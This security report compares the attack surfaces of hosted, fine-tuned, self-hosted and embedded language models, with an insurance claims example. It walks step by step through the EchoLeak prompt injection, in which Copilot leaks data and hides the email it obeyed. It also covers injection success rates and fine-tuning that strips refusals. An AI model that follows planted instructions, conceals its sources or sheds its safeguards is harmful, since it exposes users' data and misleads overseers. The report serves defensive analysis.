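# How the attack surface of generative AI changes when organisations move from hosted models to fine-tuned and open-source ones

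## What an attack surface is, and four ways of running a language model

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points where an outsider can put data in, take data out, or influence what the system does. It includes login pages, open network ports, files that the system reads when it starts, and software packages that someone else maintains. Security engineers try to keep the surface small because they have to watch every point on it, and an attacker needs only one usable point.

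A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. The simplest way for an organisation to use one is over the internet, on the servers of the company that trained it. That company then protects the model, the machines and most of the software, while the organisation protects little more than its own account, application and data. An organisation can also have a provider's model trained further on its own examples, download a publicly available model and run it itself, or buy software that has a model inside. Each of these options moves some points of attack from the provider to the organisation, and most add new suppliers.

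### Measuring an attack surface

The idea grew out of work on Windows. Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed to compare versions of a system by counting the opportunities they give an attacker, where others had counted bugs or vulnerability reports. Four years later Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, put the idea on a formal footing. (Jeannette Wing is an author of both papers.)

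They divide the resources an attacker can use into three kinds. Methods are the pieces of a program that receive data from outside or send data out, such as functions that other programs can call. Channels are the connections over which an attacker reaches the system, such as an open network socket. Untrusted data items are lasting data, such as files, cookies or database records, that both the system and the attacker can access, so an attacker can get in indirectly by writing to them. A system's attack surface is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is its methods, C its channels and I its untrusted data items.

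Each resource carries a weight, which is the damage it allows divided by the effort it takes. For a method, damage depends on the privilege with which it runs. For a channel it depends on the protocol, since some protocols let any bytes through and others restrict what the two sides can exchange. For a data item it depends on the type: a file can contain executable code, and an entry in the Windows registry cannot. Effort means, for all three, the access rights that the attacker must obtain first. The size of the attack surface is a triple of sums:

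⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) ⟩

Here d is damage, e is effort, and the sums run over all methods m, all channels c and all data items i.

A plain count of entry points leaves out both damage (d) and effort (e), and Manadhata and colleagues call it misleading for that reason. In an example with invented numbers, server A has ten methods that only administrators can call, each with a damage of 2 and an effort of 4. Server B has two methods that anyone can call without logging in and that run with full control of the machine, so each has a damage of 10 and an effort of 1. A's surface is five times as large as B's by count, but the weighted sum is 10 × 2/4 = 5 for A and 2 × 10/1 = 20 for B, so B is the greater concern.

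The three sums are kept separate, so if a change to a system lowers one and raises another, the measure cannot be used to tell whether the attack surface grew or shrank overall. For example, an organisation that stops sending its data to a provider closes a channel, but the model file it downloads instead is a new untrusted data item. A large attack surface means that an attacker who finds a bug will probably need less effort to use it and do more harm with it, but it does not mean that the software has many bugs.

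Manadhata and colleagues designed their approach for ordinary servers and tried it on two mail servers and two file-transfer programs. They find methods by searching source code for calls that read or write data. This suits language models poorly, because a model's behaviour lies in its weights, where there is no code to search, and the model has no privileges of its own. According to the *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), models have no access control for data inside them or in the prompt. What an attacker gains by steering a model therefore depends on the records and tools that the surrounding program supplies. The attack surface of such a system probably can't be calculated exactly, but the ratio is still useful as two questions about any entry point: what could someone do with it, and what would they need to have first?

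### The parts of a language model system

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy, run and change the model. If the maker publishes that file, the model is called open-weight. Many people call these models "open-source", although the makers rarely publish the training data.

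Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand letters paired with the right replies. It changes the weights, so it can affect any later answer, including answers on subjects the examples didn't cover. Fine-tuning can also keep the original weights fixed and produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server loads on top of the base model. One base model can work with many adapters.

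Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance four instead of sixteen, so the model fits on a smaller machine. A model with eight billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. The rounding changes the weights slightly, so a quantised model is not quite the one its maker tested.

A model hub is a public site for downloading models, and Hugging Face is the largest. Anyone with an account can upload models, so hubs carry other people's fine-tuned and quantised versions of a model alongside the maker's original. An inference server is the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Ollama and vLLM are two well-known examples. The server listens on a network port, and who can reach that port depends on how the operator configured the server.

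A gateway passes an organisation's requests on to several model providers, which saves developers from writing separate code for each one. It also keeps the organisation's keys to all of those providers in one place.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model to appear only under a condition they chose, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. Without that condition the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

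### Who controls what

Organisations mostly use language models in four ways. The simplest is to call a hosted model, which means sending text to the provider's servers and getting text back. An organisation that fine-tunes through the provider also uploads training examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model and runs it on the provider's servers. Self-hosting means downloading an open-weight model, optionally fine-tuning it, and running it on machines the organisation owns or rents. An embedded model comes inside other software, such as a document scanner, and runs where that software runs.

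| | Hosted model | Fine-tuned at the provider | Self-hosted open-weight model | Embedded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider, including the fine-tuned version | Organisation has its own copy, and so may anyone else | Vendor chooses them; the copy sits on the organisation's machines |
| Training data | Provider | Provider for the base model, organisation for the added examples | The model's maker for the base model, organisation for any added examples | The model's maker and the vendor |
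| Servers | Provider | Provider | Organisation, or the cloud company that rents it machines | Organisation, mostly with the vendor's settings |
| Logs | Provider keeps its own; organisation has those of its application | As for a hosted model, and the provider also has the training files | Organisation | Organisation, if the vendor's software writes any |
| Updates | Provider sets the dates | Provider; the fine-tuned version ends with its base model | Organisation has to find and install them | Vendor issues them, organisation installs them |

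The AWS guide divides deployments differently, into five scopes ordered by how much the customer owns, from a public chatbot to a model the customer trains from scratch. Fine-tuning is a single scope wherever the resulting model runs, so the scheme doesn't distinguish whose servers hold the weights, which matters a good deal to an attacker. Another scope covers business software with AI features, where AWS says the customer controls only its own data and the provider controls the rest. An embedded model fits that description less neatly, because the vendor picks the model but the customer's machines run it.

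Hosted and downloaded models each have advantages when it comes to control over updates. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Fine-tuned versions are retired with their base model, so every customer's fine-tuned version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working when those models shut down on 14 January 2027. A downloaded model has no end date, but if someone finds a flaw in its weights, each copy keeps the flaw until its owner replaces the file, and the maker may not know who the owners are.

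Fine-tuning through the provider is also becoming harder to get. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new users in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Organisations that want a model adapted to their own work will have to look elsewhere, and open-weight models are the obvious alternative.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, sets out the duties an organisation takes on when it does so. It assigns every component of an AI system to exactly one accountable party. In its example, a customer chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads and then follows). The model's provider is responsible for how easily the model can be manipulated this way, and for documenting that weakness. The platform's provider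 is responsible for isolating customers from one another. The application's developer should have prevented the chatbot from reaching the data, and the organisation that deployed it should have decided which data it could see.

Several companies share these duties when a model is hosted, but an organisation that self-hosts takes over more of them. It becomes responsible for what CoSAI calls model serving: securing the interface that receives requests, running the model in isolation, checking that its files are intact when they load, and monitoring its output. If it fine-tunes the model, it also does part of the model provider's work. Microsoft adds filtering of harmful inputs and outputs to the list. Its own hosted services have a filter built in, but a downloaded model lacks one until somebody sets it up. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished applications, and to leave custom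 models to those with deep expertise. It sells finished applications, but the list of duties gives its advice some support.

### One claims assistant, built four ways

Insurance is a good example because insurers already use all these techniques. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though mostly at the trial stage. Common uses included extracting data from invoices and medical reports. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 38% of insurers in the same survey supply the model with passages from their own records when a question comes in, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Another 21% said they fine-tune, and 27% do neither.

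Suppose an insurer wants a claims assistant. A customer uploads a claim form, a garage's invoice and perhaps a doctor's letter. The assistant extracts the facts, looks up the policy and the customer's earlier claims, and drafts a recommendation. A human claims handler reads the draft and decides.

Some entry points exist however the insurer builds the assistant. The claimant's documents come from outside, and so, indirectly, do the records of earlier claims. A dishonest claimant can write instructions for the model into an invoice, and none of the four arrangements prevents this, because the assistant has to read invoices. All four also need software packages written by other people, even if it is only a small one that sends requests to a provider.

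If the insurer calls a hosted model, its attack surface grows to include the key to the provider's service, which the insurer's application must store somewhere, and any claims data the provider keeps, which may include medical details.

Fine-tuning at the provider leaves those two points in place and adds a third, the training examples, which here are several thousand old claims with the handlers' decisions. Uploading them creates a second copy of the insurer's data, and the model may repeat parts of them to anyone who can query it. AWS therefore advises treating a fine-tuned model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data in its training set. The examples also give attackers a way to influence the model, because claimants wrote much of the text in the old files and a patient fraudster could have written some of it.

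Self-hosting removes the provider's key and the provider's logs, which is a real gain for an insurer with medical files. It adds a weights file from a hub, perhaps an adapter or a quantised version made by a stranger, an inference server with a network port, and a much longer list of packages. If the insurer fine-tunes the model, the training examples remain part of the attack surface.

For the embedded version, suppose the insurer buys claims-handling software that uses its own small model to read scanned documents. The vendor chose the model and its settings, and delivers new versions with its software updates. The software may run an inference server that nobody at the insurer configured or recorded in an inventory.

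| Entry point | Versions that have it | What an attacker could do | What the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that come with a claim | All four | Steer the draft on that claim; reach other customers' records if the assistant can | A claim to file |
| Records that the assistant looks up | All four | Steer drafts on later claims | An earlier claim on file, or access to the database |
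| Software packages around the model | All four, most of them in the self-hosted one | Run code inside the insurer's network | Control of one package or of its release process |
| Key to the provider's service | Hosted; fine-tuned at the provider | Run up bills; query the fine-tuned model | A copy of the key |
| Prompts and logs at the provider | Hosted; fine-tuned at the provider | Read claims, medical details included | A way into the provider's systems |
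| Fine-tuning examples | Fine-tuned at the provider; self-hosted if fine-tuned | Change the model's behaviour on every claim | Access to the training files, or old claims among them |
| Weights and adapters from outside | Self-hosted; embedded, by way of the vendor | Plant a backdoor; in some file formats, run code | Control of the file or page that the insurer or vendor downloads from |
| The inference server's port | Self-hosted; some embedded | Use the model; attack the machine it runs on | Nothing, if the port is open to the internet without a password |
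| The vendor's updates | Embedded | Replace the model or the software around it | Access to the vendor's release process |

The four versions have almost the same number of rows. The hosted one has five entry points, and the one with fine-tuning at the provider has six. The self-hosted one has five, or six with fine-tuning, and the embedded one also has five or six. They differ in the last two columns. An attacker has to get past a large provider's security staff to read claims in its logs, but can use an inference server that someone left open just by finding it. However, one break-in at a provider can expose many customers at once, while a break-in at the insurer exposes only the insurer.

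### Is there a shift at all?

Whether organisations are moving from hosted models to fine-tuned and open-source ones, as this report's title implies, depends heavily on what one counts.

Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) gives the widest view. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found that 81% of organisations use managed AI services, which a provider runs for them, and that 68% of the organisations with self-hosted models get at least some of those models through third-party software. SiliconANGLE (2026), a trade publication, adds from the full report that 63% of organisations self-host models, and that 18% of these self-host only models that came inside other software. Together, these figures imply that about 43% of all the organisations have at least one embedded model, and that about 11% self-host only embedded models. Some of those 11% may well believe that they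 do not self-host.

On the same web page, Wiz also gives a figure of 90% for self-hosted models, but this looks like a mistake. Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2026) gives 90% as the figure for self-hosted AI software, which is a broader category.

The data are configuration records, inventories of AI components and hands-on investigations from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. Such records show that a model is present but give much less information about how heavily it is used, so a forgotten file on a test server may count as much as a model that answers customers all day. A survey of clouds also misses models on office laptops and in private data centres. According to SiliconANGLE, Wiz describes its numbers as lower bounds and does not present them as a measure of worldwide adoption.

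Traffic data show a different pattern. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway and publishes a monthly index of the traffic through it. The index measures volume in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 29% in June, while accounting for less than 4% of spending. By July they had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites a figure of 62% of tokens for a single day, 22 August.

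Vercel counts traffic to four laboratories (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) that serve their own models, so the growth it reports is not a rush into self-hosting. A customer who sends requests to DeepSeek through the gateway is calling a hosted model whose weights are public. The entry points are those of any hosted model, but a different company runs it. The growth is also narrower than the token share suggests. By Vercel's count, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June.

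Spending data gives the lowest estimates of open-model use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) uses payments American businesses make through Ramp's financial software. In August 2026, 43.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 39.8% paid OpenAI, and only 3.6% (6.4% of those that spend anything on AI) paid for a routing platform, which is Ramp's proxy for using open models. These platforms also sell closed models, so Ramp thinks the true figure is probably lower. That seems right for paid access, but a company that downloads a model from a hub pays nothing for it, and its payment data shows only a larger bill for rented machines.

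Developers report the highest use of open models. In SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, a survey with Mozilla of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Closed models lead in production, where 63% of their users run them, compared with 51% for open models. This amounts to about 45% of all respondents for closed models and 40% for open ones. Developers' complaints about open models included deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure costs, which a provider would otherwise handle. Model quality was among the least common complaints.

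These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Wiz counts a company that has one embedded model it has never noticed, but Vercel and Ramp do not. A company that sends billions of cheap tokens to DeepSeek adds much to Vercel's token volume but little to its spending figure. A developer who tries an open model on a laptop for a weekend may appear only in SlashData's survey. Wiz's count is the most useful of the four for assessing attack surface, because an attacker can get in through a model even if nobody uses it.

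Some companies have replaced closed models with open ones. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters has built a model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen for document-review tasks that used to run on Claude, and that the legal technology firm Harvey, which had built its product on closed models, has trained a new model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The same article cites Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, who found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

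Most of the evidence suggests that organisations are adding self-hosted models to managed services rather than replacing one with the other. Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2025) reports that the share of organisations with managed AI services rose from 70% to 74%. A year later it was 81%, and self-hosting had grown too. If 81% use managed services and 63% self-host, at least 44% must do both, and half of the developers in SlashData's survey use open and closed models side by side. An insurer that does both has to protect a provider's key and secure an inference server, and its claims software may contain a third model that it has not yet found.

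## The hosted service: DeepSeek's exposed database and the EchoLeak flaw

An organisation that calls a hosted model depends on the provider's security. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database of chat logs open to the internet. That month researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, that let an outsider steal a company's internal data by emailing one of its employees. Customers could not have prevented either problem, and each provider fixed its own for every customer at once.

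### A database without a password

Soon after DeepSeek became famous for R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, researchers at Wiz examined the company's systems from outside. They listed about 30 DeepSeek subdomains, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot's page and the documentation. They then looked beyond the two ports that websites normally use and found two more open ones. It took them minutes to find a database behind these ports that had no password and let anyone run queries from a web browser.

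One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They contained chat histories and secret keys in plain text, along with details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server, though Wiz did not try this.

Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports that Wiz wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Wiz got no reply, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Satter's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says* reports that Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak put the time at less than an hour. By then the data had been open for some time, and The Jerusalem Post quotes Luttwak as telling Reuters that "we believe we're not the only ones who found it".

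The database was on DeepSeek's machines and no customer setting affected it, so customers could have protected their data only by not sending it to DeepSeek, for example by downloading R1 and running it on their own machines. The chat logs appeared to come from DeepSeek's free assistant, so there is less evidence that requests from business customers leaked. But if a company's staff had pasted documents into the free assistant, the logs may well have included them.

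Providers also depend on software written by others. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025), a survey of threats to language model systems, mentions a case in which a fault in an open-source package caused ChatGPT to leak users' names, email addresses and payment details.

### How EchoLeak worked

To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches their emails, files and Teams messages and puts the relevant passages into the model's prompt. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but the emails it searches can come from anyone.

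Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at the security firm Aim Security turned this into an attack:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model, but words them as if they were for the employee and never mentions AI. Microsoft had a filter to catch such instructions before they reached the model, and this wording got past it.
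2. The employee later asks Copilot about something unrelated. The attacker can't know what the question will be, so the email is long, covers many common office topics, and repeats the instructions under each. One of these passages is likely to match the question.
3. The prompt now contains the question, private company data and the attacker's text. The model follows the attacker's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information and writes it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server.
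4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The address is that of an image, which a browser loads without a click. By requesting the image, the browser sends off the data in the address.
6. Copilot's web page allowed images only from approved sites. One of those sites was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker.

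The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot did not list it as a source. At most, the employee might have noticed a broken image. Edelman, Rando and colleagues (2026), who include staff of AI companies and of the US and UK governments' AI institutes, call this concealment. Users usually see only the final answer, so they have no reason to suspect an attack that leaves no trace in it.

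Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of it on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals had used it. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have stopped the attack before the fix.

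### Why the flaw can appear in all four arrangements

EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions arrived in an email. In a direct injection, the attacker types them into the chat. Microsoft (2025) describes the risk as the model misinterpreting data as instructions. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

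In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) compare this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that by accepting only input in a strict format, but an email in ordinary English has no such format. They also write that prompt injection was largely theoretical before EchoLeak, which seems too strong, because the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that the same kind of leak had already turned up in a dozen products. EchoLeak was unusual because the victim didn't have to click on anything or point Copilot at the malicious text.

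According to Willison (2025), this kind of theft is possible whenever a system combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. None of these depends on who runs the model, so self-hosting doesn't solve the problem. The insurer's claims assistant has the first two by design, and the third may come from the page that displays its drafts or from an agent's tools and add-ons. The attack could work even if the model's server had no internet connection, because in EchoLeak the data left through the employee's browser. An embedded model that only turns scanned pages into plain text carries less risk, because it has few private records to reveal and no obvious way to send them anywhere.

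The bigger change in responsibility comes when an organisation builds its own application. Microsoft wrote Copilot's search, its filters and the page that displayed answers, so it was responsible for fixing their flaws. An insurer that builds a claims assistant writes those parts itself and is responsible for their flaws, even if OpenAI hosts the model. It also has fewer ways to fix them. Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, but a claims assistant that ignored outside documents would be useless.

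### How well current models resist

Models have become much harder to fool since EchoLeak. In late 2025, tests by the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack got through Claude Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. So repeated attempts helped the attacker a lot, but some of the model's defences held however often the attacker tried.

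The Decoder, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that by July 2026 attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, and zero across 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. OpenAI's models resist attacks typed into the chat much better than instructions that arrive in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. OpenAI's figures imply rates of 0.01% and 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

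Part of this resistance comes from software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked the browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them. A downloaded model comes without such safeguards.

Most of these figures come from the companies that make the models, and the tests cover only attacks that somebody thought of. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor, contains successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though it also advertises PromptArmor's products. More training on known attacks may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain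 the same one many times.

An insurer should therefore not treat a rate of 2% or 3% as safe. A dishonest claimant whose first attempt fails can file another claim, and loses almost nothing if nobody notices the failure. After 6,000 attempts to trick one AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) accepted that attacks had become much harder but still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. Microsoft likewise tells its customers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to design their systems to contain them.

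### Which model is answering?

These test results apply to particular models with particular safeguards. A customer of a hosted service receives text and a model name, and has to trust that the name is right. This matters more for open-weight models, because many companies may offer the same model.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied such offers in the last quarter of 2025. They used request logs, price lists and test calls from AI Ping, a Chinese service that forwards customers' requests to various providers. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone was available from 23 companies. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the official one, but speed, reliability and the maximum length of text accepted varied widely. Some providers responded slowly in under 0.3% of cases and others in almost 5%.

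Some providers also sometimes marked a failed request as successful and returned an empty reply. This could become a security problem if, for instance, an insurer used a model to screen documents for hidden instructions and its software took an empty reply to mean that the model had found none.

Li and colleagues did not check whether each provider ran the weights it named. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers think the choice of provider matters, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest in the paper. The differences in price and service are still plausible, since anyone with accounts at several providers can check them.

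In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's own service for the model V4 Flash with six other companies' versions, looking for differences in the model itself. They used only ordinary requests to test those six. The team works at Tencent, which also sells cloud services.

The main test consists of 12 prompts that ask the model to choose among a few digits, sometimes with stated odds. DeepSeek's service reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to its next word, so one request per prompt is enough to learn how often each digit should appear. The researchers then sent each prompt 50 times to each provider and counted the answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

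D(Q‖P) = Σ q(i) ln( q(i) / p(i) )

Here p(i) is the probability of answer i at DeepSeek, q(i) is its probability at the other provider, and the sum runs over all possible answers. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If DeepSeek's version chooses evenly between two digits, D is 0.13 when the other provider's version chooses one of them 75% of the time, and 0.56 when it chooses that digit 97% of the time. A provider's score is the average D over the 12 prompts, minus what chance alone would produce.

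| Provider of V4 Flash | Deviation score | Coding-agent tasks passed, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.001 | 48 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 46 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 33 |
| Ark | 0.159 | 53 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 38 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 52 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 45 |

All six outside providers deviated from DeepSeek's own service. For each of them, a faithful copy would have had less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of showing so large a gap. Testing one provider this way costs about a third of a cent.

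The test can't show why the answers differ. A provider might use a quantised model, an older version, a different model, or the right weights with different server software. DeepInfra had declared that it stores the weights in 8 bits, and the other five had declared nothing about precision. A deviation also doesn't mean that the model is worse. Ark and StreamLake passed more of the coding tasks than DeepSeek itself, and scores on a set of hard science questions were not clearly related to the deviations. DigitalOcean did worst on the coding tasks, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, which may be due more to slow servers than to altered weights.

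A single check can also miss an intermittent problem. In a second test, Wu and colleagues had each provider generate 20 long sequences and measured how far each sequence deviated from DeepSeek's probabilities. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven services, but its worst runs deviated about twice as far as those of DeepSeek's own service. A dishonest provider could defeat both tests by recognising the test prompts and answering only those with the genuine model.

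The method also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. The maker's own service can provide one for an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model usually have no independent copy. Neither paper tested whether the deviating versions were easier to manipulate. An organisation that chooses an open model for its resistance to prompt injection therefore can't assume that a third-party host's version is equally resistant.

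### The security case for self-hosting

Self-hosting removes the provider's logs and key as points of attack. For an insurer that handles medical records, this is probably the best security argument for running its own model.

A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner replaces it. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, after newer versions came out, and suggest that they did so because they had already tested their applications with the older models. A provider can withdraw a hosted model at short notice. The security company Reco writes that Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after a US government decision. The withdrawal seems to have been temporary, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes Fable 5 as the company's most capable general-access model. But losing a model for even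 a few days would be a problem for an insurer whose claims process depended on it.

The hardware for a large model is expensive. According to the official guide for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, which Wu and colleagues cite, the smallest installation for long inputs needs 16 specialised processors. Many organisations therefore rent access to open models from a third party. They then lose the main advantage of self-hosting, because their prompts again go to an outside company, and they can't be sure which weights that company is running.

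An organisation that runs its own model gives up the work that a good provider does for all its customers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every Copilot customer without their having to do anything, although the fix took about four months. Microsoft has since kept adding defences to Copilot, and some attacks that researchers reported earlier no longer work.

Large providers can also run tests that few insurers could. OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. In indirect prompt injection tests against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Providers also see traffic from many customers, which helps them detect abuse. When a researcher shared what looked like dangerous output from Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce such material, SecurityWeek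 reports. It also determined that some of the output had not come from Fable 5.

DeepSeek's open database shows that not every provider is so careful, and a company that can run servers securely may be safer without a careless one. But self-hosting mainly protects against the provider's failures. An insurer can still make DeepSeek's mistake itself by leaving its own inference server or log database open to the internet.

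## Fine-tuning experiments in which models lost their safeguards

Organisations usually fine-tune a model to get better answers in their own line of work. In experiments since 2023, such training has often also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The first results were alarming, but newer ones vary widely with the model, the data and the training settings, and in some of them training on ordinary data barely weakened the safeguards.

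### Why refusals are fragile

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes plenty of harmful material. Its maker then trains it on much less data to follow instructions and decline certain requests, a stage researchers call alignment. Cisco suspects that alignment only steers a model away from harmful answers, without removing them.

Fine-tuning changes the same weights again. Each example consists of a system prompt s (the developer's standing instructions), a user's message u and the desired answer a. Training looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

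− Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

The sum covers all the examples and shrinks as the model gives the desired answers a higher probability p. It has no term that rewards refusals, so if the examples contain none, training can gradually remove the model's tendency to refuse without increasing the sum.

A small change to a model may be enough to stop it refusing, because a refusal often depends on the first few words of an answer. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that every refusal by Llama-3.1-8B in one test began with "I cannot". After they trained the model to operate websites, it became much more likely to start its answers with words that led into the task, and it went ahead with it.

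### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They measured the effect with 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' policies forbid. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

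The experiments used three kinds of data. The first paired openly harmful requests with answers that the models should have refused to give. The second used inoffensive conversations to give the model a new identity as a completely obedient assistant. The third was Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers commonly use for fine-tuning.

| Training data | Examples | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7b-Chat |
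|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 10 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Openly harmful | 100 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| New identity | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary) | Thousands | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary) | Thousands | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. This is the most dramatic result, but it requires someone who wants to remove the safeguards. The Alpaca and Dolly results matter more to an ordinary business because they involved no harmful intent. Refusals weakened more in some categories than in others, with fraud and malware among the worst affected. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples made the damage worse, so careless settings can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data are harmless.

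### Where Cisco's figures come from

Fine-tuning is widely said to triple the success of attacks and make harmful output 22 times as likely. Both figures come from a study that Robust Intelligence (2024), a security company that Cisco later bought, announced in May 2024. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B with three versions that Microsoft researchers had trained further on biomedical, financial and legal text. They gave each model 250 harmful requests that used known tricks for getting past refusals, and scored the answers from 0 to 4 for compliance and for harmfulness.

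The "tripled" figure is a ratio of average compliance scores. The original model averaged 0.54, and the other three averaged between 1.66 and 1.73. The difference is real, but it doesn't mean that three times as many attacks succeeded.

For the other figure, 22, Cisco counted answers with a harmfulness score above 1. These made up 1.6% of the original model's answers and 26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6% of the three fine-tuned models' answers, about 17 times the original's share. The figure of 22 compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and 0.264/0.736 is 22 times 0.016/0.984. Cisco writes "more likely" near the top of its post and "greater odds" further down, and most readers will take the two phrases to mean the same thing.

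VentureBeat's *Cisco Warns* reported this as a rise of 2,200%, but 22 times the original level would be a rise of 2,100%, and the measured rates rose by roughly 1,600%. It also reports that the biomedical and legal models fared worst, but the three models differed by at most three harmful answers out of 250.

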